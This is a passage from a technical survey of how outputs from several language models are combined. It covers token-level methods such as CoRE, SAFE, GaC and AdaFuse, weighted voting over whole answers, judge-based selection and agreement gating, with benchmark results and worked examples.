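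Much of CoRE's benefit on SAMSum may therefore come from giving the main model more weight. With three models, CoRE always gives the main model more weight than plain averaging does, at least half instead of a third. The experiments don't include the obvious control, a weighted average with the main model's weight fixed at about 0.65 and no consistency check. Running it alongside CoRE would take no extra compute, and CoRE would have to beat it to show that measuring agreement helps.

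### Small gains with DeePEn

DeePEn merges the models in a shared space of anchor tokens, so CoRE's filter doesn't apply to it directly. Zeng and colleagues rescaled each model's description in that space into a probability distribution and measured consistency there. The average score across PIQA, NQ and MMLU rose from 62.04 to 62.15 with two models and from 62.36 to 62.46 with three. They attribute the small gains partly to DeePEn's identical anchors and partly to its shared space, which already encourages agreement.

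They also remark that MinED and UniTE, which can do worse than DeePEn on their own, overtake it with CoRE, but this is only partly true. With pairs of models, DeePEn without CoRE still has a higher average on these three benchmarks than MinED with CoRE (61.33) or UniTE with CoRE (61.66), although both do better than it on NQ. With three models, the averages are nearly equal.

### Faults outside the tests

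None of these experiments involved a hostile model. Unlike random noise, an attacker could choose probabilities that keep the gaps small or pull the reference toward a wrong token. Zeng and colleagues also used one fixed prompt format for each benchmark, with four worked examples before each question on GSM8K, five on TriviaQA, NQ and MMLU, and none on PIQA or SAMSum. Changing the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so an ensemble that is stable under one format may not be under another.

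The tests also barely cover long reasoning. Of the six benchmarks, only GSM8K requires it, and its reference solutions average just 272 characters. Yun and colleagues found that plain UniTE scored 15.2 points below the better of its two models on harder mathematics with longer solutions, but they did not test CoRE.

With two models at the standard setting, CoRE cannot correct errors that both models make. For any given pair of model weights, a token's merged score never falls when either model gives it a higher probability. So if both models rank the same token first after alignment, CoRE does too.

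One of the paper's examples seems to contradict this. An MMLU question asks how many grams a person weighing 62 kg should receive at a dose of 15 mg per kg. InternLM, Qwen and the plain ensemble all chose 9.3, while CoRE chose the right answer, 0.93. Under the formulas, this can happen with a one-letter answer only if translating Qwen's or InternLM's letters changed their ranking. The example is therefore poor evidence that CoRE corrects shared mistakes.

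An example from GSM8K is easier to explain, because the two models made different errors. The question was how many of 13 toy sets a boy had left after selling some to buy video games. InternLM answered 30 and OpenChat answered 11. Plain averaging gave 13, while CoRE gave the correct answer, 2. CoRE's reasoning was still faulty, because it treated $30 worth of unsold toys as money spent "on other things" and then divided that amount by the price of a set.

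### Later comparisons

No independent team appears to have repeated the tests of CoRE, and later papers on related methods have left it out of their comparisons. One is the AdaFuse paper by Cui and colleagues, which shares five authors with the CoRE paper, including Zeng.

The results for AdaFuse show why outside tests matter. AdaFuse merges spans of words instead of tokens, and its average score in its own paper was higher than those of all four rival ensembles. *ThinkFuse* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on two small reasoning models, with Qwen3-4B as the main model and Ministral-3B as the assistant. AdaFuse scored below Qwen3-4B alone on four of five benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it scored 72.6 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 92.0. On the fifth, a version of NQ, it raised accuracy from 29.5 to 38.5 per cent. The assistant alone scored only 67.0 per cent on GSM8K but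 was much closer to the main model on NQ.

Cui and colleagues' own results for plain UniTE show the same contrast. They combined Llama 3.1 with a newer version of Mistral:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 34.24 | 32.05 | 38.95 |
| TriviaQA | 78.97 | 77.27 | 81.38 |
| GSM8K | 81.05 | 61.71 | 64.59 |

The ensemble beat both models on the two benchmarks where they were about equally good. On GSM8K, where they were 19 points apart, it did little better than the weaker one. This pair would make a good independent test of CoRE, because it would show whether CoRE can repair the large loss on GSM8K and keep the gains on the other two benchmarks.

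## Deciding at which tokens to combine

An ensemble can fail on long answers even when its members are about equally good. InternLM3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) gained slightly from UniTE on one-letter MMLU answers. But when Yun and colleagues had the pair write out solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, the models scored 74.8 and 72.4 per cent alone and only 59.6 per cent when merged at every token.

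Some methods avoid this loss by merging at fewer tokens, and others by merging whole words. CoRE gives assistants less influence when the models disagree, whereas methods that merge at fewer tokens bring in the other models only where there is disagreement or doubt.

### How one badly cut word spoils an answer

Suppose one model's tokenizer splits the name "Sofia" into "So" and "fia", while another's has a single token for it. If the ensemble writes "So", this creates a boundary mismatch, because the second model has to continue from a point where its own tokenizer would not have split the text. Yun and colleagues call such a token "OOV-like", after "out of vocabulary", although "So" is in the second model's vocabulary. The problem is that "So" followed by "fia" hardly ever appeared in this model's training data, because its tokenizer joined them.

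*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in single models, using prompts that end partway through a token. Leading models assigned the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they assigned it when the prompt ended at a token boundary. Larger models were no better and often worse.

One of Yun and colleagues' examples, a question about Sofia and Tess each picking a number from 1 to 10, shows how the error spreads.

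1. The ensemble begins the name with a fragment and continues with the wrong character, writing "SofÃa". "Ã" is how the first byte of an accented letter often appears on its own, so a model may have been heading for the Spanish spelling "Sofía".
2. The misspelled name is now part of the text that both models read. The ensemble still lists the square numbers correctly.
3. When the name comes up again, the ensemble writes "Sof" and then repeats "Ã" without ever reaching an answer.

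Other failures are harder to notice. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 each correctly answered $75 when asked how much 30 days of yogurt would cost, at two yogurts a day and four for $5. When combined at every token, they produced fluent text and worked out the correct price of $1.25 per yogurt, but gave a wrong final answer of $18.75. It isn't clear whether a boundary mismatch caused this error.

Such errors are more likely in long answers. If one token in a thousand started an error, a three-token answer would contain one 0.3% of the time and a 500-token solution 39% of the time. The risk also depends on which models are combined. Yu and colleagues found over 90% tokenizer agreement on a list of common English words, but the tokenizers of InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 agree on only 40 to 60% of the same list.

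### SAFE: draft, check, merge

Yun and colleagues propose SAFE ("Stable And Fast LLM Ensembling"), which works on top of UniTE or GaC and decides at which tokens those methods combine the models. The best model becomes the drafter and the others become verifiers.

1. The drafter writes five tokens by greedy decoding.
2. Each verifier's tokenizer cuts the text, including the draft, in its own way. The verifier then reads the draft in a single pass, which gives its probabilities at every position.
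3. The program goes through the draft from left to right, looking for the first token at which merging is both safe and necessary. It is safe if every verifier's tokenizer also cuts the text just before that token. It is unnecessary if the drafted token is every verifier's first choice, or if its average probability across all the models is above 0.5.
4. At that token, the program merges the distributions, writes the most probable token and discards the rest of the draft. The drafter continues from there. If no token qualifies, the whole draft stays.

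Suppose the text so far is "The answer is". The drafter writes "Incorrect" as three tokens, and the single verifier has one token for the whole word:

| Drafted token | Text before it | Is merging safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Inc | The answer is | Yes |
| orr | The answer is Inc | No, the verifier would not cut after "Inc" |
| ect | The answer is Incorr | No, the verifier would not cut after "Incorr" |
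| because | The answer is Incorrect | Yes |

At "Inc", the program compares the drafter's probability for "Inc" with the verifier's for "Incorrect". Let the drafter give "Inc" 0.55 and "Correct" 0.45. With invented numbers for the verifier, there are three possible outcomes:

| Verifier: "Incorrect" | Verifier: "Correct" | Average for the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.575 | Keep the draft, since both conditions hold |
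| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.515 | Keep the draft, since the average is above 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.425 | Merge, and write "Correct" |

In the last case, the program throws away "Inc", "orr" and "ect". In the other two, the drafter finishes the word without interference.

The draft has to be long enough to show whole words. If it ended at "Incorr", the verifier's tokenizer might cut that fragment after "Inc", and the program would miss the mismatch. Drafts of three tokens were slightly less accurate than drafts of five. Drafts of eight were at least as accurate but slower, because the program discards more of them.

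SAFE also handles votes split by different tokenizers. If no token reaches 0.5 after merging, each candidate above 0.1 receives the probability of all longer tokens that begin with it, a step Yun and colleagues call "sharpening". In the earlier example of GaC's split vote, "Canberra" and "Can" had 0.3 each and "Sydney" had 0.4. Sharpening raises "Can" to 0.6, so it wins. On three benchmarks, sharpening raised UniTE's average with SAFE from 81.93 to 82.42 per cent, and merging with the product instead gave 82.73.

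The boundary check, however, protects the verifiers but not the drafter. If the drafter is the model with a single token for "Canberra", and the merged token is "Can", the drafter has to continue from an unfamiliar fragment.

### Why agreement makes merging unnecessary

Let $p_k(t)$ be the probability that model *k*, after alignment, gives to the drafted token *t*, and let $\bar p(t)$ be the average over all *K* models. The program can skip merging if no other token has a higher average probability.

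If *t* is the first choice of every verifier, it is the first choice of every model, because the drafter picked it greedily. Then $p_k(t) \ge p_k(u)$ for every *k*, and adding up these inequalities gives

$$\bar p(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(u) = \bar p(u)$$

If instead $\bar p(t) > \tfrac12$, all the other tokens share what is left, so

$$\bar p(u) \le 1 - \bar p(t) < \tfrac12 < \bar p(t)$$

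Neither condition is required for *t* to win, so the program sometimes merges and gets the drafted token back. This takes extra time but doesn't change the output.

The first argument holds only if alignment leaves each model's first choice in first place. Suppose the drafter gives "Inc" 0.45 and "Correct" 0.40, while the verifier gives "Incorrect" 0.4, "Correct" 0.3 and "Correctly" 0.3. The models' first choices agree, so SAFE keeps "Inc". But if the drafter has no token for "Correctly", UniTE adds that token's probability to "Correct", which would then beat "Inc" in the merge by 0.50 to 0.425.

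With two models, both conditions also work for the product rule, since $p+q>1$ implies $pq>(1-p)(1-q)$. With three or more, a near-zero probability from one model can stop the product rule from choosing a token whose average probability is above 0.5.

### What SAFE achieves

| Models | Benchmark | Best member | UniTE at every token | UniTE with SAFE | Tokens merged with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
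| InternLM3, Qwen2.5 | MATH500 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 77.4 | 3.82% |
| Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 | MATH500 | 72.8 | 43.4 | 76.4 | 4.69% |
| InternLM3, EXAONE 3.5 | MATH500 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 4.72% |
| All three | MATH500 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 4.12% |
| InternLM3, Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | 91.81 | 75.06 | 92.04 | 5.16% |
| Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 | GSM8K | 91.81 | 77.03 | 92.72 | 5.60% |
| InternLM3, EXAONE 3.5 | GSM8K | 90.45 | 89.31 | 90.75 | 5.55% |
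| All three | GSM8K | 91.81 | 91.28 | 92.04 | 5.14% |

SAFE clearly repairs the damage from merging at every token, but the gains over the best member are less certain. A gain of 2.6 points on MATH500 is 13 problems, and a gain of 0.23 points on GSM8K is three. The damage is severe in two of the pairs and slight in the third, and the three-model ensemble beat its best member on MATH500 even without SAFE.

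Merging so few tokens can be enough because most tokens are easy to predict. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) estimates that models write about 80% of tokens with low entropy, and calls the rest "decision forks" that steer the reasoning. In Yun and colleagues' tests, SAFE merged about three times as many tokens on general questions as on mathematics, probably because there are more ways to phrase an explanation than an equation.

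InternLM3 averaged 82.87 per cent over five benchmarks on its own and 84.20 per cent when SAFE combined it with Qwen2.5. Adding EXAONE 3.5 as a third model raised the average only slightly, to 84.59 per cent.

SAFE with UniTE scored below the best member in 3 of 20 comparisons, all with InternLM3 and EXAONE 3.5. The largest loss was 0.89 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, even though the experimenters kept only the BBH subjects on which the models were about equally good, which favors merging. They attribute such losses to weaker models that raise a wrong token to the highest average probability. In the toy case, for example, the main model gives Canberra 0.6 and the assistant gives Sydney 0.7, so the first choices differ and Canberra's average is only 0.4. SAFE would merge and write "Sydney". SAFE makes merging less likely to garble the text, but the merged token can still be wrong.

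Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 tokenize more than 99% of the common words identically, so boundary mismatches should be rare:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | 49.8 | 85.90 |
| UniTE | 54.0 | 79.98 |
| UniTE with SAFE | 55.6 | 84.08 |
| GaC | 52.4 | 85.37 |
| GaC with SAFE | 59.4 | 86.66 |

UniTE still lost almost six points on GSM8K, and SAFE recovered only part of that. One possible reason is that a list of English words contains no numbers. Llama 3.1 groups up to three digits into one token, whereas Qwen2 gives each digit its own token, so the two can split "125" differently even if they split every word around it the same way.

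### Where the time goes

Merging less often does not by itself make an ensemble fast because, as Fu and colleagues point out, every merge still requires a pass through each model. Running the models in parallel on separate devices helps little, because the devices have to exchange data at every token.

SAFE saves time mainly because only the drafter writes tokens one at a time. A verifier reads five tokens in about the time it needs for one, since most of that time goes into loading the model's weights from memory. SAFE also keeps each model's cache, the stored results for text it has already read, and removes the last few entries after each merge so that no discarded token remains. It ran at close to the speed of a single model on answers of a few hundred tokens, but each model occupied its own graphics card.

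For sampled text, choosing one model at random for each token reduces compute further and gives the same distribution as plain averaging. Fu and colleagues measured it at 1.78 to 2.68 times the speed of running every model. But the models still continue from each other's tokens, so this does nothing to prevent boundary mismatches.

### GaC's confidence threshold

Yu and colleagues had already tried merging at only some tokens with GaC. One model acts as a gate. If its most probable token has a probability above 0.5, the program writes that token without using the others. Otherwise, it merges the models' predictions.

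They tested this on OpenChat and the larger SOLAR, with OpenChat as the gate. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Method | Average score | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat alone | 55.63 | 28.01 |
| SOLAR alone | 58.24 | 50.89 |
| GaC, merging 7.68% of tokens | 58.01 | 31.34 |
| GaC, merging every token | 59.66 | 51.32 |

The threshold kept about three fifths of the gain over OpenChat and added only 12% to OpenChat's running time. The saving was smaller with Llama 3's 8-billion and 70-billion versions. Using the larger model for 9.3% of tokens doubled the smaller one's time per token, partly because GaC kept a cache only for the gate, so the other model had to reprocess the text each time it was used.

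The threshold also happens to prevent many boundary mismatches, because a model that has begun a word is usually confident about the rest, so the program rarely merges in the middle. This explains why GaC lost far less than UniTE in Yun and colleagues' tests. The threshold doesn't prevent every mismatch, and in one chemistry problem GaC's answer ended in a run of "â" characters. Adding SAFE's checks raised GaC's score with InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 on MATH500 from 74.2% to 76.0% and reduced the share of merged tokens from 1.04% to 0.71%.

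GaC's threshold and SAFE respond differently when the main model is confident. In the toy case, the main model gives Canberra 0.6, which is above the threshold, so GaC correctly outputs "Canberra". If the main model had given Sydney 0.6, GaC would have output "Sydney" without using the assistant. So the threshold works best when the main model is rarely both confident and wrong.

### Merging whole words

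If every merged piece of text ends at a word boundary, tokenizers seldom disagree about where it ends. In Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hit the Sweet Spot! Span-Level Ensemble for Large Language Models*, this is the basis of a method named SweetSpan. Its spans all have the same number of words, and the models score them by perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t\in s}\log p(t)\right)$$

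Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the span, and a low perplexity means the span is likely under the model. If a span's highest score is more than ten times its lowest, the program drops both. It then chooses the span with the lowest average score. Dropping extreme scores keeps one model's high perplexity on a correct answer from ruling that answer out. This requires at least three models, because dropping both scores from a pair would leave none to average.

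SweetSpan combined the four best of seven models from 2023 and scored 46.32 per cent on GSM8K, while the best of the four alone scored 33.51. With two good and two poor models it still reached 36.32, but EVA, which merges token by token, fell to 26.08.

The best span length depends on the task. One-word spans worked best for NQ and short Python programs, and 16-word spans worked best for GSM8K. In a problem about ducks' eggs, for example, "She eats" and "She bakes" are equally good openings, and only a longer span shows which calculation follows. Four-word spans worked reasonably well on every task.

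AdaFuse, by Cui and colleagues, adjusts the length as it goes. Each model completes a word, and the program looks at the two highest probabilities for that word's first token:

$$\Delta = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

If $\Delta$ is at least 0.7, the model generates another word, up to three in all. Otherwise it stops. In the toy case, $\Delta$ is 0.3, so the main model would stop after "Canberra". Every model then scores every candidate by the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities, and the candidate with the lowest mean score across the models is added to the text. About 80% of rounds on NQ produced a single word, and 46% of rounds in German-to-English translation produced three.

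These are Cui and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. SQuAD asks questions about a given passage, and the translation scores measure overlap with a human translation:

| Benchmark | Better member | UniTE | SweetSpan | AdaFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 34.24 | 38.95 | 37.59 | 42.85 |
| SQuAD | 83.49 | 82.17 | 86.58 | 90.15 |
| TriviaQA | 78.97 | 81.38 | 80.75 | 82.17 |
| English to German | 31.33 | 34.98 | 33.74 | 39.83 |
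| German to English | 41.78 | 41.67 | 42.85 | 45.25 |
| GSM8K | 81.05 | 64.59 | 63.38 | 79.15 |

AdaFuse did best wherever the two models performed similarly. On GSM8K it avoided most of the loss but still scored below Llama 3.1 alone. Replacing Mistral with Qwen3 raised the score to 90.25, but Qwen3 alone reached 89.99, a difference of about three questions. AdaFuse took about as long as UniTE and was faster than SweetSpan.

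An optional setting makes each model output several candidate words when its confidence is low. The setting was off for these results, and turning it on with three candidates per model improved scores on five benchmarks.

Unlike SAFE, word-level methods can't correct a token inside a span. They also need visible word boundaries. AdaFuse ends a word at a space, which doesn't work for Chinese. A Chinese word segmenter would still sometimes place a word boundary inside a token.

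### Which method for which task

Merging is worthwhile only if the models are about equally good at the task. With 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5, GaC with SAFE roughly matched the better model on general-knowledge subjects (85.11 against 85.06 per cent). When Yun and colleagues added nine subjects on which Qwen2.5 led by more than ten points, the ensemble scored below the better model (83.79 against 84.54 per cent). A lead of about ten points on trial questions is therefore a good reason to use the better model alone.

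| Task | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single letter or other one-token answer | UniTE at every token | There is no word to cut in the wrong place |
| A name or short phrase | AdaFuse | It had the best scores on NQ and TriviaQA |
| Long reasoning | SAFE with UniTE, and the most accurate model as drafter | It prevents most boundary mismatches and is nearly as fast as one model |
| Translation between languages with spaces | AdaFuse | It improved on the better member in both directions |
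| Other open-ended text | GaC's threshold with SAFE's checks | The main model writes most of the text, which keeps the style consistent |

The advice on long reasoning applies to ordinary models that explain their steps. Yun and colleagues did not test SAFE on models trained for long reasoning, and AdaFuse did poorly when Kang and colleagues tested it on two such models.

The evidence is weakest for open-ended text. Yu and colleagues tested the threshold on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers. The small version of Llama 3 scored 8.03 out of 10 and the large version scored 8.80. The score was 8.16 when the large model supplied 7.24% of the tokens and 8.34 when it supplied 10.10%. In this test, the program used the large model's token instead of averaging, so the results show the benefit of using a stronger model for some tokens, which is different from combining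 models of similar strength.

Open-ended text often requires sampling, and SAFE then needs a different check, because agreement on the most likely token doesn't determine how often the ensemble should produce it. The program instead keeps a drafted token with probability $\min(1, P_{\text{ens}}/P_{\text{draft}})$, where $P_{\text{ens}}$ and $P_{\text{draft}}$ are the probabilities that the ensemble and the drafter assign to it. If the drafter assigns a token 0.8 and the ensemble assigns it 0.6, the program keeps it three times out of four. After a rejection, the program must sample only from tokens to which the ensemble assigns more probability than the drafter does, in proportion to the difference. Sampling from the whole ensemble distribution would produce the drafter's most likely tokens too often.

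## Combining whole answers when probabilities are hidden

With commercial models that return only text, a program has to wait for whole answers and compare them. It can't correct an answer halfway, but it avoids alignment errors and boundary mismatches.

### When a majority does worse than its best member

Suppose three models with one vote each answer yes-or-no questions independently, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right in these cases:

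| Models that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The best model and one of the others | 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 |
| Only the two weaker models | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| Total | 0.792 |

The best model alone would be right 90% of the time. The two weaker models correct its wrong answer on 3.6% of all questions, but outvote its right answer on 14.4%.

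The usual fix is to weight each vote by the logarithm of the model's odds of being right, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ for a model with accuracy *x*. The weights are then 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker models together have only 0.81, so the vote always follows the best model and accuracy returns to 0.9, the same as using that model alone. With three models and two possible answers, either one model outweighs the other two combined and decides every answer, or the result is an ordinary majority vote.

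Weights become more useful with more models. Six models with an accuracy of 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.43, so they can outvote the best model if they all disagree with it. Setting the weights requires an estimate of each model's accuracy on the intended task, normally from a set of questions with known answers. The weights also assume that the models make mistakes independently.

### Optimal weights and estimating them without known answers

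Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend these weights to questions with *K* options:

$$\omega_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

They prove that, if their assumptions hold, no other rule that uses only the models' answers is right more often. The main assumption is that the models' answers are independent given the right answer. This fails if some questions are harder for every model. They also assume that the order of the options doesn't affect a model's choice, and the program shuffles the options so that no position is more likely to be correct.

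Agreement between models is stronger evidence when a question has more options, because two independent models then seldom pick the same wrong answer. With ten options, the weights in the example become 4.39, 2.60 and 2.60, so the two weaker models can together outvote the best one, and the vote is right 92% of the time. But real questions often have one tempting wrong option, which makes models pick the same wrong answer more often than the formula assumes.

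Accuracies are first-order information in Ai and colleagues' terms. Second-order information is how often one model gives a certain answer when another model gives a certain answer. A program can measure this on any large set of questions without knowing which answers are right, and it can then work out the accuracies. For yes-or-no questions, two independent models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $c_{ij}$ satisfies

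$$2c_{ij}-1 = (2x_i-1)(2x_j-1)$$

In the example, the best model agrees with each weaker one on 58% of questions, and the weaker ones agree with each other on 52%. The left side is therefore 0.16 for the first two pairs and 0.04 for the third. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives $(2x_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so $x_1 = 0.9$, and the program has identified the best model without using any correct answers.

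The calculation depends heavily on the models making mistakes independently. Suppose the two weaker models share some mistakes and agree with each other on 60% of questions instead of 52%. The calculation then estimates the best model's accuracy at 0.68 and the weaker models' at 0.72. The resulting weights would produce an ordinary majority vote, which here is right only 76% of the time.

Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies in two ways. One fits them to all the observed rates, as in the example but with more models and options. The other first combines the answers by a rule named Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), treats the results as correct, and counts how often each model matches them. ISP gives each answer *s* a score:

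$$\text{Adv}(s) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i=s) - \sum_i \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\ne a_j} P(A_i=s \mid A_j=a)$$

Here *N* is the number of models and $a_i$ is the answer of model *i*. The first part counts the votes for *s*. The second part is the number of votes *s* would be expected to get if the models had answered differently. Suppose two models are always right and two others guess, and on a yes-or-no question the accurate models choose "yes" while the guessing models choose "no". "Yes" has 2 votes against an expected 1.67, and "no" has 2 against an expected 2.33, so ISP chooses "yes". ISP favors the accurate models' answer here because each one's answer predicts the other's.

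These are the results for four models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Phi-4. Both ways of estimating accuracies gave the same scores, in per cent:

| Task | Majority vote | ISP | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: choosing the better of two replies | 72.21 | 73.26 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.01 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
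| ARMMAN: predicting who will leave a maternal health phone program | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The weights beat the majority vote in nearly all of the 48 combinations of models and tasks that Ai and colleagues tried. Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. When at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option on an MMLU question, the right answer could at best tie. On these questions, the weights raised accuracy from 17.23 to 24.79 per cent.

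The ensemble beats the best single model by about half a point on two tasks but does worse on MMLU. Ai and colleagues leave that model out of their comparison because finding it requires known answers. That is reasonable when no answers are known, but a few hundred labeled questions would usually identify a clearly better model. Adding the weaker model from each family lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on MMLU to about 88.5 per cent, so adding weak models can hurt even when the votes use estimated weights.

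### Weights for a vote with unlimited samples

A commercial model can also answer the same question many times, which shows how often it gives each answer. *Best-of-∞* uses these frequencies to choose the weights. For each sample, the program picks a model at random, with the weights *w* as probabilities. As the number of samples grows, chance plays a smaller role, and in the limit the vote always returns the answer with the largest weighted frequency:

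$$a_q = \arg\max_j \sum_i w_i\,p^q_{i,j}$$

Here $p^q_{i,j}$ is how often model *i* gives answer *j* to problem *q*. In this limit, each problem is either solved or not for a given set of weights, so the best weights are those that solve the most training problems. Suppose there are two problems, each with one right and one wrong answer:

| | Model A gives the right answer | Model B gives the right answer | The vote is right if A's weight is |
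|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 60% of the time | 30% | above 0.667 |
| Problem 2 | 35% of the time | 90% | below 0.727 |

Each model alone solves one problem, but any weight for A between 0.667 and 0.727 solves both. Small changes to a weight usually leave the number of solved problems the same, so methods that improve weights step by step get no guidance. The paper instead turns the search into an integer program, a type of optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

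$$\max_{w,\,y}\ \sum_q y_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\left(p^q_{i,g}-p^q_{i,j}\right) \ge -m\,(1-y_q)\ \text{ for every } q \text{ and every wrong answer } j$$

The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The right answer is *g*. The variable $y_q$ is 1 if problem *q* is counted as solved, which requires the right answer to lead. Otherwise $y_q$ is 0, and the large constant *m* makes the condition easy to meet. Standard software can solve this for about ten models and a thousand problems.

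Different sets of weights often solve the same number of problems, so the method picks the set that gives the right answers the largest lead. In the toy example, this gives A a weight of about 0.706 and the right answer a lead of 2.4 percentage points on both problems. With a lead that small, it would take about 7,000 samples for the right answer to win the vote 98% of the time. The accuracy with unlimited samples can therefore be well above that of a real vote, which has a limited number.

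The weights may also fit the training problems too closely. The 93.3 per cent on AIME 2025 is the best score any weights could achieve on those thirty problems when chosen using the answers. A fairer test used AIME 2024 to choose the weights and AIME 2025 to evaluate them. The ensemble matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 groups of three models. In the other 59 it was a negative ensemble, scoring below its best member.

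### Knowing when to stop sampling

*Best-of-∞* also has a rule for stopping early when one answer is clearly ahead. After *n* samples with *s*(*n*) different answers, the program computes the probability *P* that the leading answer would also win with unlimited samples. It stops when the following ratio, a Bayes factor, reaches a chosen threshold, or when it reaches the maximum number of samples:

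$$\text{BF}(n) \approx s(n)\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

To estimate *P*, the program draws 1,000 plausible sets of answer frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution is based on the counts so far and reserves a small share for answers that have not yet appeared. The program then counts how many of the 1,000 sets have the current leading answer as the most frequent. At the paper's settings, two samples that agree give a ratio of about 37, and three give about 89. If the third sample disagrees, the ratio falls to about 4. With a threshold of 30, the program would stop after two matching answers but continue after a split.

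On MATH500, this rule let GPT-OSS-20B match the accuracy of a fixed 10 samples with an average of 3, and the accuracy of a fixed 100 with about 10. The amount of generated text fell less than the number of samples, because the rule stops earliest on easy problems, which have short solutions.

### Adding a judge that compares answers

Voting doesn't take into account the reasoning behind each answer. A judge model can read that reasoning and score each solution from 0 to 1, and the program can add up the scores for each answer instead of counting votes. These scores can be badly wrong. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the task was to find the number of paths that visit every cell of a grid once. The right answer was 254. The most common answer was 128, and the judge gave its highest score, 1.0, to a solution whose final answer was 0.

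Joint Consistency also has the judge compare solutions in pairs, on the theory that it is easier to tell which of two is better than to grade one alone. The method chooses the answer with the highest value of

$$\mu \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} h_i \;+\; \sum_{b} \bar{p}(a \succeq b) \;-\; \text{penalty}(a)$$

The first sum adds the judge's scores $h_i$ for all solutions that end in answer *a*. The second adds the judge's average probability that a solution with answer *a* is better than one with answer *b*. The penalty grows when solutions with the same answer perform differently against the same rival. The parameter $\mu$ (mu) balances scores against comparisons, and values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Without the comparisons, the method becomes a vote weighted by the judge's scores, and if the scores are also equal, it is a majority vote. Yao and colleagues reverse the formula's signs and minimize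 it, as physicists do with energy.

For example, suppose three solutions end in X, one in Y and one in Z, with scores of 0.3 for each X, 0.6 for Y and 0.2 for Z. X wins the score-weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.6. Suppose also that the judge ranks Y above each of the others with probability 0.9, and X above Z with probability 0.6. With $\mu$ at 0.5 and no penalty, the totals are 1.15 for X, 2.10 for Y and 0.60 for Z, so Y wins. Because the comparisons are averages, having more solutions does not in itself raise an answer's comparison total.

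Comparing every pair of solutions would be expensive. The program therefore samples a few solutions for each answer and compares only the most common answers. An earlier version of *Joint Consistency* reports what this cost on a set of hard mathematics problems when the judge relied on comparisons alone:

| Answers compared | Accuracy | Cost of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (score-weighted vote) | 62.5% | $0.83 |
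| 4 | 85.6% | $1.85 |
| 10 | 85.6% | $13.44 |
| 20 | 63.1% | $38.75 |

Comparing more than a few answers wasted money, and comparing 20 removed the whole gain. This may be because an answer can get a high total by beating many rare, poor answers.

These problems were chosen because models seldom solved them and gave many different answers, so the judge had a lot to correct. On four complete mathematics competitions, with half of the available solutions, Joint Consistency scored between 94.3 and 100 per cent. The score-weighted vote scored at most two points lower, and slightly higher in a few tests with fewer solutions. Most of the gain came from the five hardest questions in each competition, where accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4 points.

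The judge's own ability makes these results harder to interpret. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, Joint Consistency raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B's solutions on AIME 2025 to 86.2 per cent, from 77.0 under a majority vote. But GPT-OSS-20B reaches 90.0 per cent when it answers the same questions itself and votes over unlimited samples, so a strong judge is also worth testing as the model that answers. In a cleaner test, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged its own solutions. The majority vote scored 83.1 per cent, the score-weighted vote 85.5 and Joint Consistency 87.1.

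### Agreement as a gate

A system can also use agreement to decide whether to accept an answer. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) gives the simplest form of this rule, which is to compute a score *s*(*x*) for how well the models agree on question *x* and pass the question on if the score is below a threshold $\theta$.

On yes-or-no questions, at least two of three models always agree, so a gate that requires only two would accept everything. If it requires all three, the models from the first example pass 34% of the questions, with an accuracy of 95.3%. On the remaining 66%, the best model is right 87% of the time. Using that model for those questions gives an overall accuracy of 90%, exactly the same as using it for every question. The gate therefore improves accuracy only if something better than the best model answers the rest.

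Agreement between models is evidence that an answer is right, but far from proof. *FORUM* (2026) tested models on finding the object in an image that a phrase describes. Answers were right 31% of the time when no other model agreed, 60% when two of three models agreed and 85% when all three did. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five models labeled passages of text by theme. Human coders had assigned the same label 12.2% of the time when only one model assigned it, and 63.0% of the time when all five did. Models can agree because they share a mistake. An agreement threshold chosen by trial also gives no guarantee about the error rate.

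What should happen to a question that fails the gate depends on what is available.

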